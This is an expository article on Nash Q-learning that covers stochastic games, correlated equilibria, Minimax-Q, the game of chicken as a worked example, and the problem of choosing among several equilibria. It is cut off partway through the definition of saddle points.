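# Nash Q-learning and its limits in stochastic games where players have different utilities

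## Background: Q-learning, stochastic games and three kinds of equilibrium

Nash Q-learning is an algorithm for learning to act in games where several players move at the same time and each has its own reward. Junling Hu and Michael Wellman published it in 1998 and described it more fully in 2003. It changes one step of Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method for a single decision-maker. In Q-learning, the learner estimates the value of the next situation by assuming it will take its own best action there. In Nash Q-learning, each player instead assumes that everyone will play a Nash equilibrium there, which is a set of independent strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

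The substitution is natural, but it causes most of the algorithm's difficulties. A game can have several Nash equilibria with different payoffs, and nobody knows a fast general way to find even one. Players in a Nash equilibrium also randomise independently, so they cannot coordinate the way drivers do at a traffic light. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria allow that coordination. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so Nash Q-learning can arrive at one, but it leaves out those in which the players' choices are linked. In some games, the equilibria it leaves out give the best outcomes.

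### One learner

The usual model of a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), a reward function R and a discount factor γ. At each step the agent observes the state s, takes an action a and receives a reward, and the process moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means here. The agent wants a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, can do as well as one that uses the whole history.

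The discount factor γ is part of the problem's definition, and changing it can change the optimal policy. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) illustrate this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a toy Mars rover. The rover's best first move is left when γ = 0.95, for an expected return of 4.1, but right when γ = 0.5, for an expected return of 0.

Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. This Q-function satisfies

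Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, ·),

where the sum runs over next states and the maximum over the actions available there. An agent that has the table Q\* needs no model of the world: it takes the action with the largest entry in the current state's row.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan analysed in a 1992 paper, estimates this table from experience. After each step the agent changes one entry:

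Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ].

The quantity r + γ max Q(s′, ·) is the target, and the step size α sets what fraction of the way the entry moves towards it. Suppose the entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best entry in the next state is 10 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and with α = 0.1 the entry rises from 5 to 5.5.

The target depends on the same table that the agent is still learning, so it is not obvious that this should work. The explanation starts with an idealised update that uses the true transition probabilities and revises every entry at once. If corresponding entries in two tables differ by at most d, their largest entries in any state also differ by at most d, and averaging over next states cannot widen that gap. The rewards are the same and cancel, so multiplying by γ leaves a difference of at most γd. An update that shrinks distances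 like this is a contraction, and the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point, which repeated updates approach from any starting table. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 10 falls below 0.1 within 44 updates.

The real agent sees one sampled next state and not the average over all of them, so its targets are right on average but noisy. Small steps average the noise away. If α is 1/k at the k-th visit to a state and action, the entry is simply the mean of all the targets so far. More generally, Albrecht and colleagues give the conditions on the step sizes for each entry as

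Σ αₖ = ∞ and Σ αₖ² < ∞.

The learning rates must have an infinite sum so that the agent can correct any initial guess, however wrong, and their squares must have a finite sum so that the noise in its estimates shrinks to zero. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, but it can otherwise choose actions in any way while it learns.

These guarantees apply in the limit, so they give a user little idea of how much data is enough. People also commonly use a constant step size, which violates the condition on squared step sizes, because the theoretically sound schedules can be slow. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that most early analyses of Q-learning were asymptotic, and that standard versions of the algorithm need more samples than necessary in some regimes.

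Averaging out the noise works much the same way with any number of players. The contraction may not carry over to games, because it relied on the maximum never increasing the difference between two Q-tables, and a multi-player algorithm has to replace the maximum with another operation.

### Many learners

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, also called Markov games, in 1953. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2022) presents them as a generalisation of Markov decision processes. They keep the set of states and the discount factor, but each player i has its own actions and its own reward function rᵢ. All players choose at once. In state s, their joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) determines each player's reward rᵢ(s, a) and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. A stochastic game with one player is a Markov decision process, and one with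 a single state is an ordinary game that the players repeat.

Games can be classified by how the players' reward functions relate. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero. In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same reward. A general-sum game places no restriction on the rewards, so it can mix shared and opposed interests. A small change to the rewards can move a task from one class to another. Albrecht and colleagues describe a foraging task in which agents move around a grid collecting items, some of which take two agents to lift. The task is a common-payoff game if every agent earns a point whenever anyone collects an item, but it is general-sum if only the agents who did the lifting earn the point.

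A player's Q-function in such a game needs an entry for every joint action, because its reward depends on what the others do:

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) vᵢ(s′).

Here vᵢ(s′) is the discounted reward that player i expects from state s′ onward. For a fixed state s, the values Qᵢ(s, ·) for all the players define a one-shot game, called the stage game at s. Its payoffs include discounted future rewards as well as the immediate reward, so an action with a lower immediate reward can be the better choice in the stage game if it leads to a more valuable state.

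A Nash equilibrium of the whole stochastic game is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can raise its expected discounted reward by switching policy while the others keep theirs. The standard existence theorem for finite one-shot games does not guarantee such an equilibrium, because players could condition on ever longer histories, which makes the space of strategies infinite-dimensional. Shapley proved existence for two-player zero-sum stochastic games. In 1964 Fink, and concurrently Takahashi, extended the result to any finite number of players with arbitrary rewards. Ozdaglar and colleagues state that an equilibrium in stationary policies always exists if there are finitely many players, states and actions and the discount factor is below one.

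If every player except i keeps a fixed stationary policy, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. A policy is optimal in that process exactly when no change of action at a single state would improve it. So stationary policies form a Nash equilibrium of the stochastic game exactly when, at every state, they form a Nash equilibrium of the stage game built from those policies' values. This makes it reasonable to try to solve a stochastic game by repeatedly solving one-shot games.

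Shapley had already extended value iteration to two-player zero-sum stochastic games. All equilibria of a zero-sum one-shot game give a player the same payoff, called the value of the game. Like the maximum, the value changes by no more than the largest change in the payoffs, so the contraction argument still holds. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that general-sum games have no counterpart to this iteration, because different equilibria can give a player different payoffs and there is no longer a unique value.

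### Three equilibrium concepts

The definitions are easiest to state for a one-shot game, where player i receives payoff uᵢ(a) from the joint action a. Here a₋ᵢ denotes the actions of everyone except player i, and P is a probability distribution over joint actions.

It helps to picture a mediator. The mediator draws a joint action from P and privately tells each player its own part. Everyone knows P, but no player sees what the mediator told the others. P is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if obeying is always a best response to the others' obedience. Seven (2026), in *Correlated optimin*, writes the condition compactly. For every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ,

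Σ P(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0, summing over a₋ᵢ.

P is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) if no player would rather commit to a fixed action before hearing anything. For every player i and every action bᵢ,

Σ P(a) [ uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0, summing over all joint actions a.

Seven notes that a CE and a CCE differ in when a player decides whether to deviate. Under a CE, a player can decide after hearing its recommendation, whereas under a CCE it must accept or reject the whole scheme in advance. Players therefore have fewer ways to profit from deviating under a CCE, so more distributions qualify as CCEs.

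A Nash equilibrium is a CCE in which the players randomise independently, so P is a product distribution, P(a) = p₁(a₁) × … × pₙ(aₙ). For such a distribution, the CCE inequalities mean that no player can do better by switching to a fixed action while the others keep their strategies, which is the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium.

**Every Nash equilibrium is a CE.** In a Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so a recommendation to player i does not change player i's beliefs about what the others will do. Every action that player i uses with positive probability is a best response to those beliefs, so following each recommendation is optimal.

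**Every CE is a CCE.** Forges and Ray (2024) show this in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* by fixing bᵢ and adding up the CE inequalities over all recommendations aᵢ, which gives the CCE inequality for bᵢ.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-shot game has at least one Nash equilibrium, so every such game also has a CE and a CCE.

The CE and CCE conditions are linear in the unknown probabilities P(a), because each P(a) is multiplied only by a known payoff. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, observes that the correlated equilibria therefore form a convex polyhedron, so any mixture of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium. Nash equilibrium also requires players to choose their actions independently, so P(a) must equal a product of unknown probabilities. This condition is nonlinear, and a mixture of two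 Nash equilibria is usually not a Nash equilibrium.

Because the CE inequalities are linear, the CE with the largest total payoff can be found with a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The program maximises Σ P(a) [u₁(a) + … + uₙ(a)] subject to the CE inequalities, P(a) ≥ 0 and Σ P(a) = 1. Replacing the CE inequalities with the CCE ones gives the CCE with the largest total payoff. For n players with m actions each, Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria*, count nm(m − 1) inequalities for CE and nm for CCE. With two players and ten actions each, there are 180 inequalities for CE and 20 for CCE, in 100 unknowns.

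Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), give the running time as polynomial in the number of outcomes. The number of outcomes is mⁿ, so the running time can still be long when there are many players.

### The game of chicken

Two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses to Dare (drive on) or to Chicken (swerve). The row player's payoff comes first.

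| | Dare | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Chicken** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

If one driver is sure to swerve, the other prefers to dare, for a payoff of 7 instead of 6. If one is sure to dare, the other prefers to swerve, for 2 instead of 0. So (Dare, Chicken) and (Chicken, Dare) are both Nash equilibria, and in each the payoffs sum to 9. If both swerve, the payoffs sum to 12, but this is not an equilibrium because either driver would switch to Dare.

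There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. Suppose the other driver dares with probability q. Daring then has an expected payoff of 7(1 − q), and swerving has 2q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 4q. A driver is willing to mix only when these are equal, at q = 1/3. Each driver's expected payoff is then 14/3, and the sum is 28/3, or about 9.33. Because the drivers randomise independently, one time in nine both dare and get nothing.

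Aumann considers a scheme in which a mediator prevents the crash by choosing among the other three outcomes, (Chicken, Chicken), (Dare, Chicken) and (Chicken, Dare), with probability 1/3 each. A driver told to dare knows that the other will swerve, and obeys. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to dare or swerve, so expects 4 from swerving and 3.5 from daring, and also obeys. Each driver gets 5 on average. No mixture of the three Nash equilibria can match that, because the two drivers' average payoffs add up to 10 under this scheme and to at most 28/3 in any of the equilibria.

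The best CE does better still. Let x be the probability that both swerve, y that only the row player dares, z that only the column player dares, and w that both dare. The CE inequalities come to

- 2z ≥ x and 2y ≥ x, for drivers told to swerve;
- y ≥ 2w and z ≥ 2w, for drivers told to dare.

The payoff sum is 12x + 9(y + z). Since y + z is at most 1 − x, the sum is at most 9 + 3x. Adding the two inequalities for swerving gives x ≤ y + z ≤ 1 − x, so x is at most 1/2 and the sum is at most 10.5. The distribution x = 1/2, y = z = 1/4, w = 0 reaches this maximum and gives each driver 5.25. Forges and Ray give the best CE for any game of chicken with payoffs a < b < c < d and b + d < 2c. It puts probability (d − c) / [(b − a) + 2(d − c)] on each outcome where exactly one driver dares. With payoffs 0, 2, 6 and 7, this probability is 1/4, which matches the values of y and z above.

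If the best scheme had both drivers swerve more often, a driver told to swerve would do better by daring. Under the scheme as it stands, that driver believes the other will swerve too with probability 2/3, so swerving and daring have the same expected payoff, 14/3.

| Equilibrium | How the drivers play | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Row dares, column swerves | 7, 2 | 9 |
| Nash | Row swerves, column dares | 2, 7 | 9 |
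| Nash | Each dares independently with probability 1/3 | 14/3, 14/3 | 28/3 |
| CE | Equal chances of the three outcomes without a crash | 5, 5 | 10 |
| Best CE | Both swerve 1/2; each dares alone 1/4 | 5.25, 5.25 | 10.5 |

People seem able to use such schemes, though imperfectly. Forges and Ray review a laboratory experiment on the game of chicken in which Duffy and Feltovich found that subjects followed about 75% of recommendations when the scheme was a correlated equilibrium and 53% when it was not.

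No CCE improves on 10.5 in this game, although CCE conditions are generally weaker. Each driver has only two actions, so committing to Dare changes a driver's behaviour only when the recommendation was Chicken. The CCE inequality for Dare is therefore the CE inequality for disobeying Chicken, and likewise with the actions swapped. By the same reasoning, CE and CCE coincide whenever every player has two actions. This is consistent with Michael Neely's observation in *A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games* (2013) that the two concepts have equally many inequalities only when all players have exactly two actions.

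With three actions the sets can separate. Forges and Ray reproduce an example from Moulin and Vial's 1978 paper, which introduced the idea of a CCE without naming it:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top always gives the row player a higher payoff than Bottom, and Left always gives the column player a higher payoff than Middle. Once Bottom and Middle are eliminated, Top is better than Centre for the row player and Left is better than Right for the column player. The only CE, and so the only Nash equilibrium, is therefore (Top, Left), which gives each player 3. A distribution that puts probability 1/3 on each diagonal cell gives each player an average of 4. The best fixed action against the other player's behaviour averages only 8/3, so this distribution is a CCE. It is not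 a CE, because a row player told to play Bottom can infer that the column player will play Right, and would switch to Top to get 4 instead of 2. The players can get the extra payoff only if they commit before hearing their recommendations and something enforces that commitment.

In a stochastic game with several stages, the mediator can also speak at different times. Forges and Ray give an example from Roger Myerson in which player 1 first chooses between stopping, which gives each player 3, and continuing to a second stage. In that stage, both players move simultaneously and get (2, 7) or (7, 2) if they coordinate and nothing if they do not. If all the advice comes before play begins, player 1 will never continue with a plan to accept 2, so player 2 can never expect more than 3. But if a public coin toss between the stages determines which way they coordinate, each player expects 4.5 from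 the second stage, and player 1 is willing to continue. Anyone making a claim about correlated equilibria of a stochastic game therefore has to specify when the players receive their recommendations, as well as what they may do after hearing them.

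## 1994 to 1998: from zero-sum games to Nash Q-learning

### Why Q-learning loses its guarantee

A player in a stochastic game can run ordinary Q-learning and treat everyone else as part of the environment. It then keeps one entry Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) for each of its own actions, an approach known as independent Q-learning. The trouble is that its average reward for an action depends on what the other players do:

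r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), summing over a₋ᵢ,

where π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) is the probability that the others choose a₋ᵢ in state s. The transition probabilities depend on π₋ᵢ in the same way. If the others never change their policies, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process and Q-learning works. If they are learning too, π₋ᵢ keeps changing, and so does the correct value of every entry.

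In the game of chicken, a learner's table can fall far behind the true values of its actions. Suppose a driver who cares only about immediate rewards has dared 1,000 times against an opponent who always swerved. With a step size of 1/k at the k-th try, the entry for Dare is the average payoff so far, which is 7. If the opponent switches to always daring, the true value of Dare immediately drops to 0, but the driver must crash 2,500 times before the entry falls to 2, the payoff from swerving.

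In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey* (2003), Shoham, Powers and Grenager make two objections to independent Q-learning. Its Q-values leave out the other players' actions, and the maximum Q-value is no longer a sensible estimate of the next state's value. Learning a value for each joint action deals with the first objection, because rᵢ(s, a) and p(s′ | s, a) do not depend on anyone's policy. The second objection remains. In chicken, the row driver's largest payoff over all joint actions is 7, but the driver gets it only if the other driver swerves.

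Independent Q-learning can do well even without a guarantee. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, simulated two firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. In the symmetric equilibrium each firm produces 3 units, and independent Q-learners averaged 2.95 over 20 runs. They also settled at the equilibrium in a similar game in which firms set prices. But neither game requires the firms to randomise. Q-learning normally ends with a single best action in each state, which an opponent in rock-paper-scissors can beat every time.

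### Minimax-Q

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a replacement for the maximum in two-player zero-sum games. The learner keeps a table Q(s, a, o), where a is its own action and o is the opponent's. One table is enough, because the opponent's values are the same numbers with the opposite sign. The value of a state is the highest expected reward that the learner can guarantee there, whatever the opponent does:

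V(s) = max over π of [ min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o) ].

Here π is a probability distribution over the learner's actions, and the sum runs over those actions. The learner finds π and V(s) with a linear program. It chooses the probabilities π(a) and a number v so as to make v as large as possible, subject to

- Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o) ≥ v for every opponent action o;
- π(a) ≥ 0 for every a, and Σ π(a) = 1.

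Suppose that the table at some state reads as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3 | −1 |
| **Down** | −1 | 1 |

If the learner plays Up with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p − 1 against Left and 1 − 2p against Right. The smaller of these payoffs is largest where they are equal, at p = 1/3, so the value of the state is 1/3. Taking the maximum entry would give 3, and committing to either action would guarantee only −1.

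The rest of the algorithm is close to Q-learning. After taking action a against o, receiving r and arriving in s′, the learner sets

Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, o) + α [ r + γV(s′) ].

The learner then solves the linear program at s again and stores the new policy and value. It must observe the opponent's action to identify which entry to change, but it needs no information about the opponent's reward.

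Minimax-Q converges because its update, like Q-learning's, is a contraction. This holds because the value of a zero-sum game never changes by more than the largest change in its payoffs. If no entry in a state's table changes by more than d, a strategy that guaranteed the old value v still guarantees at least v − d, so the value cannot fall by more than d. The same argument with the old and new tables swapped shows that the value cannot rise by more than d.

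Littman, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, recalls that he could not prove at the time that minimax-Q converges, although it "sure seemed like it should". The proof came out of later work with Csaba Szepesvári. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, extended many of the results for single-agent reinforcement learning to a model that includes two-player games. The theorem in Szepesvári and Littman (1999), *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, makes the method easy to reuse, because one can show that a learner that updates one entry at a time converges by checking a simpler algorithm that updates all entries together. For minimax-Q, the simpler algorithm is Shapley's value iteration from 1953. These results apply in the limit of infinite learning, and Lee (2023) later analysed minimax-Q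 after a finite number of steps.

The guarantee does not depend on how well the opponent plays. *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Veloso, 2000) points out that minimax-Q finds the equilibrium even if the opponent never settles on a fixed strategy, as long as the opponent keeps trying all of its actions. This works because a zero-sum game has a single value, which the learner can compute without knowing which equilibrium the opponent is playing.

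Littman tested the algorithm on a simplified game of soccer. Two players move on a 4 × 5 grid, and one of them has the ball. Each turn, both choose to move in one of four directions or stand still, and the computer carries out the two moves in random order. A player carrying the ball loses it by trying to enter the other's square, so a defender who can predict the attacker's moves can block forever by standing where the attacker wants to go.

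Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning. For each algorithm, one learner trained against random moves and the other against a copy of the same algorithm. Littman then froze the policies and ran three tests. In the last test, each policy played a "challenger", a new Q-learner trained specifically to beat it.

| Algorithm | Training opponent | Wins against random play | Wins against hand-built player | Wins against challenger |
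|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

Neither Q-learning policy won a game against its challenger, not even the one that had done best against the hand-built player. Littman attributed that earlier success to luck, because the policy happened to include a perfect defence against the hand-built player. The minimax-Q policies did much better against their challengers but did not break even, as an optimal policy would against any challenger, so a million training steps had not been enough to learn an optimal policy.

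Minimax-Q plays safely and does not try to exploit an opponent's mistakes, so it wins fewer games against weak opponents. In 100,000 steps against random play, the Q-learner that had trained on random play completed 11,300 games and won nearly all of them, while the minimax-Q policies completed 6,500 and 7,200. Littman also saw a computational problem, since the learner must solve a linear program at every step, and suggested that approximate solutions might be enough.

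Minimax-Q makes less sense when the players' interests are not opposed. In chicken, a driver can guarantee at most 2, by swerving. If both drivers reason this way, both swerve and get 6, so each undervalued the state by 4. The calculation assumes the other driver would crash just to hurt them. Littman had wanted to include general-sum games in the 1994 paper but could not work out anything concrete in time.

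### Hu and Wellman's algorithm

In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Wellman (1998) addressed the general-sum case by replacing Littman's minimax with a Nash equilibrium. *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information* (Hu, 1998), a summary of a doctoral thesis, describes the two-player version. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) gives the fuller account.

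The algorithm estimates a table of Nash Q-values for each player. The Nash Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward that player i expects if the players take the joint action a in state s and follow a particular Nash equilibrium of the whole stochastic game from then on. The players do not know the transition probabilities or one another's reward functions, so they must learn these values from experience.

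To find an equilibrium of the stage game, a player needs everyone's payoffs in it. Those payoffs are Q-values that the other players hold privately. Each player therefore keeps its own copy of every other player's table and updates it by watching the rewards that the other player receives. With n players, each one does the following:

1. Start with n tables Q₁, …, Qₙ, one per player, with an entry for every state and joint action. The entries can all be zero.
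2. In the current state s, choose an action, sometimes at random so as to explore.
3. Observe the joint action a, all the rewards r₁, …, rₙ and the next state s′.
4. Treat the entries Q₁(s′, ·), …, Qₙ(s′, ·) as the payoffs of a one-shot game, and compute a Nash equilibrium σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) of it.
5. Work out each player's expected payoff in that equilibrium, Nashⱼ(s′).
6. Change one entry in each of the n tables:

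Qⱼ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qⱼ(s, a) + α [ rⱼ + γ Nashⱼ(s′) ], for j = 1, …, n.

7. Continue from s′.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), which adapts the algorithm to a board game for seven players, has an explicit formula for the payoff in step 5:

Nashⱼ(s′) = Σ σ(a′) Qⱼ(s′, a′), where σ(a′) = σ₁(a′₁) × … × σₙ(a′ₙ).

The sum runs over all joint actions a′, and the product means that the players randomise independently.

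Bowling and Veloso noticed that minimax-Q and Nash Q-learning follow the same template, which combines the usual Q-learning step with a method for solving one-shot games. The two algorithms differ only in that method. In the zero-sum case, the template also gives Shapley's value iteration when the players know the rules of the game, so minimax-Q is a noisy version of an iteration that converges. Hu and Wellman had no such iteration to build on, and they proved convergence only under strong conditions on the stage games that arise during learning.

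**Solving the stage game.** With two players, step 4 usually uses the Lemke–Howson algorithm. In a Nash equilibrium, each action either has probability zero or is a best response to the other player's strategy. Lemke–Howson drops this requirement for one action and moves step by step through pairs of strategies that satisfy it for all the others, until it reaches a pair that satisfies it for every action. Dropping the requirement for a different action can lead to a different equilibrium.

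Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023), in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, warn that calling Lemke–Howson at every step can be slow. It can also fail in degenerate games, where ties between actions leave the algorithm's next step unclear. Learning starts with such a game if all the entries are initially zero, because every action then ties with every other. The choice of equilibrium doesn't affect the update in that case, since every payoff is zero, but the program still has to handle the ties. Lemke–Howson does not apply to games with three or more players, which need other, generally slower methods.

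**Learning rates and exploration.** The step sizes must satisfy the same two conditions as in Q-learning, for every combination of a state and a joint action. Only one entry in each table changes at each step, the one for the combination that just occurred. The players must also try every joint action in every state infinitely often. No player can ensure this alone. Suppose each player has five actions and picks one at random 20% of the time. An action that a player would otherwise avoid then comes up on 4% of visits to a state. A joint action that two players would both avoid comes up about once in 625 visits, and one that three players would all avoid about once in 15,625.

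The players do not have to follow the equilibrium while they learn, because the target uses the computed equilibrium payoff at s′, not the action anyone takes there. In Medhin and colleagues' version, the players do draw their actions from the current equilibrium. Hu and Wellman also built an online version that balances exploring with using what the player has already learned.

### What the players must see and store

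Hu's players do not need to know anyone's reward function in advance, but they must observe every player's rewards as they arrive. This is demanding because a shop, for example, can see a competitor's prices but usually not its profits. Tesauro, who proposed an alternative called Hyper-Q learning, objected that multi-agent versions of Q-learning require knowledge of the other agents' payoffs and Q-functions, and assume that all the other agents play game-theoretically at all times.

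| Algorithm | What a player observes besides the state and its own action | Tables per player | Entries per table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | Its own reward | 1 | States × own actions |
| Minimax-Q | Its own reward and the opponent's action | 1 | States × joint actions |
| Nash Q-learning | Everyone's actions and rewards | n | States × joint actions |

For Nash Q-learning, each player's memory therefore holds

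n × |S| × |A₁| × … × |Aₙ|

numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |Aᵢ| is the number of actions available to player i. Littman's soccer game has 760 states, since the two players can occupy 20 × 19 pairs of squares and either can have the ball. With five actions each, independent Q-learning needs 3,800 entries, minimax-Q needs 19,000 and Nash Q-learning needs 38,000. These are small tables, but they grow exponentially with the number of players. In a game with 100 states and five actions per player, two players need 5,000 entries each, six need about 9.4 million and ten need about 9.8 billion.

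Most of this storage is duplication. If the players start from the same tables, use the same learning rates and always select the same equilibrium, they make identical updates. Every copy of Qⱼ then matches player j's own table, so one central computer could do all the players' work with a single set of n tables. Ozdaglar and colleagues regard algorithms that need coordination and heavy computation at each step as ways of computing an equilibrium, not as models of how self-interested players would naturally learn.

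*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (2014) describes the computation needed to solve a game at every step as a drawback of both Hu and Wellman's approach and Littman's. Nash Q-learning requires more computation because it cannot rely on linear programs in general-sum games.

### One player and zero-sum games

Nash Q-learning includes both earlier algorithms as special cases. With one player, a joint action is just that player's action, and a Nash equilibrium of the stage game is any choice that maximises Q(s′, ·). Its payoff is max Q(s′, ·), so step 6 becomes the ordinary Q-learning update.

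In a two-player zero-sum game, r₂ = −r₁. If both tables start at zero, every update keeps Q₂ equal to −Q₁. Every stage game is therefore also zero-sum, and player 1's equilibrium payoff in it is the minimax value V(s′). The update to Q₁ is then the same as Littman's, and the second table is redundant.

The tables can become opposites even if they don't start that way. The two rewards cancel, so the target for the sum Q₁ + Q₂ is γ times an average of the same sum at the next state. That target is always smaller in size than the largest sum in the tables, and with enough visits to every entry the sum shrinks to zero.

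Common-payoff games do not simplify in the same way, because the stage game may have several equilibria with different payoffs even though all the players' tables can be identical. Suppose two players get 2 each if they both choose A, 1 each if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone. A player who selects this equilibrium in step 4 will record a value of 1 for a state where each player could have earned 2.

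### A worked update

Suppose two players are in a state s where all their entries are zero. They take a joint action a, each receive a reward of 0, and arrive in s′, where their current entries are the payoffs of the game of chicken. The learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9.

If both players select the equilibrium (Dare, Chicken), its payoffs are 7 for the row player and 2 for the column player. The new entries are

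Q₁(s, a) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 7) = 0.63,

Q₂(s, a) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.18.

In the mixed equilibrium each player expects 14/3, so both entries become 0.1 × 0.9 × 14/3 = 0.42.

| Equilibrium selected at s′ | Row player's own entry | Column player's own entry |
|---|---|---|
| Both select (Dare, Chicken) | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Both select (Chicken, Dare) | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| Both select the mixed equilibrium | 0.42 | 0.42 |
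| Each selects its own favourite | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The first three rows all apply the algorithm correctly to the same experience. If a mediator used the best correlated equilibrium, the state would be worth 5.25 to each player and the entry would be about 0.47. Nash Q-learning cannot value the state at 5.25 for both players here, because it uses only equilibria in which the players randomise independently.

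The last row shows what happens if the players do not agree on an equilibrium. Each records a value that assumes a payoff of 7 at s′, but the two payoffs in chicken add up to at most 12, so they cannot both get 7. If they keep returning to s and taking a, while the entries at s′ stay the same, each player's own entry will approach 6.3. But when each plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers at s′, both dare and get nothing.

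The players' copies of the Q-values now disagree too. The row player has 0.63 for itself and 0.18 for the column player, while the column player has 0.18 for the row player and 0.63 for itself. The next time they need the value of s, they will solve different stage games, so the mistake can spread to the states that lead to s.

Players can also be too pessimistic. If each selects the other's favourite equilibrium, each records 0.18, and the entry approaches 1.8 with repetition. Both then swerve at s′ and get 6 each, worth 5.4 after discounting.

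A shared rule for selecting equilibria would prevent these mismatches, but the details matter. If the rule is to choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the drivers in chicken play the mixed equilibrium, even though they sometimes crash. Rawat used a similar rule in the simulations of competing firms, choosing the highest joint payoff among equilibria in which nobody randomises. In chicken that rule produces a tie because both such equilibria total 9. Shoham and colleagues object more generally that if the players need an "oracle" to coordinate their choices, it is unclear why they should use learning for coordination.

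The players cannot put off choosing an equilibrium until they have finished learning. Bowling and Veloso explain that the equilibrium selected at one state determines its value, which affects the equilibria at the states that lead to it. The number of possible combinations of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of states. If ten states each had a stage game like chicken, with three equilibria, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Hu and Wellman acknowledged the problem in 1998. They recommended the algorithm for games with a unique Nash equilibrium and said that players in other games should combine it with other learning techniques.

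## 1998 to 2003: the convergence proof, its flaw and its repair

In 1998, Hu and Wellman published a proof that Nash Q-learning converges to a Nash equilibrium if the stage games meet certain conditions. In 2000, Michael Bowling showed that the proof depended on a false lemma. Hu and Wellman published a corrected theorem in 2003. It is sound, but its conditions are so strict that it guarantees little for most games in which the players' interests are partly shared and partly opposed.

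### Global optimal points and saddle points

Both versions of the theorem concern two kinds of Nash equilibrium, which Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo (2023) define formally in *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation*. Let uᵢ(σ) be player i's expected payoff in a stage game when the players use strategies σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ).

A **global optimal point** is a joint strategy σ that gives every player its highest possible payoff:

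uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(ρ) for every player i and every joint strategy ρ.

A stage game has a global optimal point exactly when a single joint action gives every player their highest payoff. This is because an expected payoff is an average over joint actions, and it reaches the maximum only if every joint action played with positive probability does. A global optimal point is always a Nash equilibrium, since no player can gain by deviating from it. A game can have several such points, but each player gets the same payoff at all of them, as *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) notes in a proof that relies on Hu and Wellman's conditions.

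A **saddle point** is a Nash equilibrium σ at which no player loses if the others deviate:

uᵢ(σ) ≤ uᵢ(σᵢ, ρ₋ᵢ) for every player i and all strategies ρ₋ᵢ of the others.

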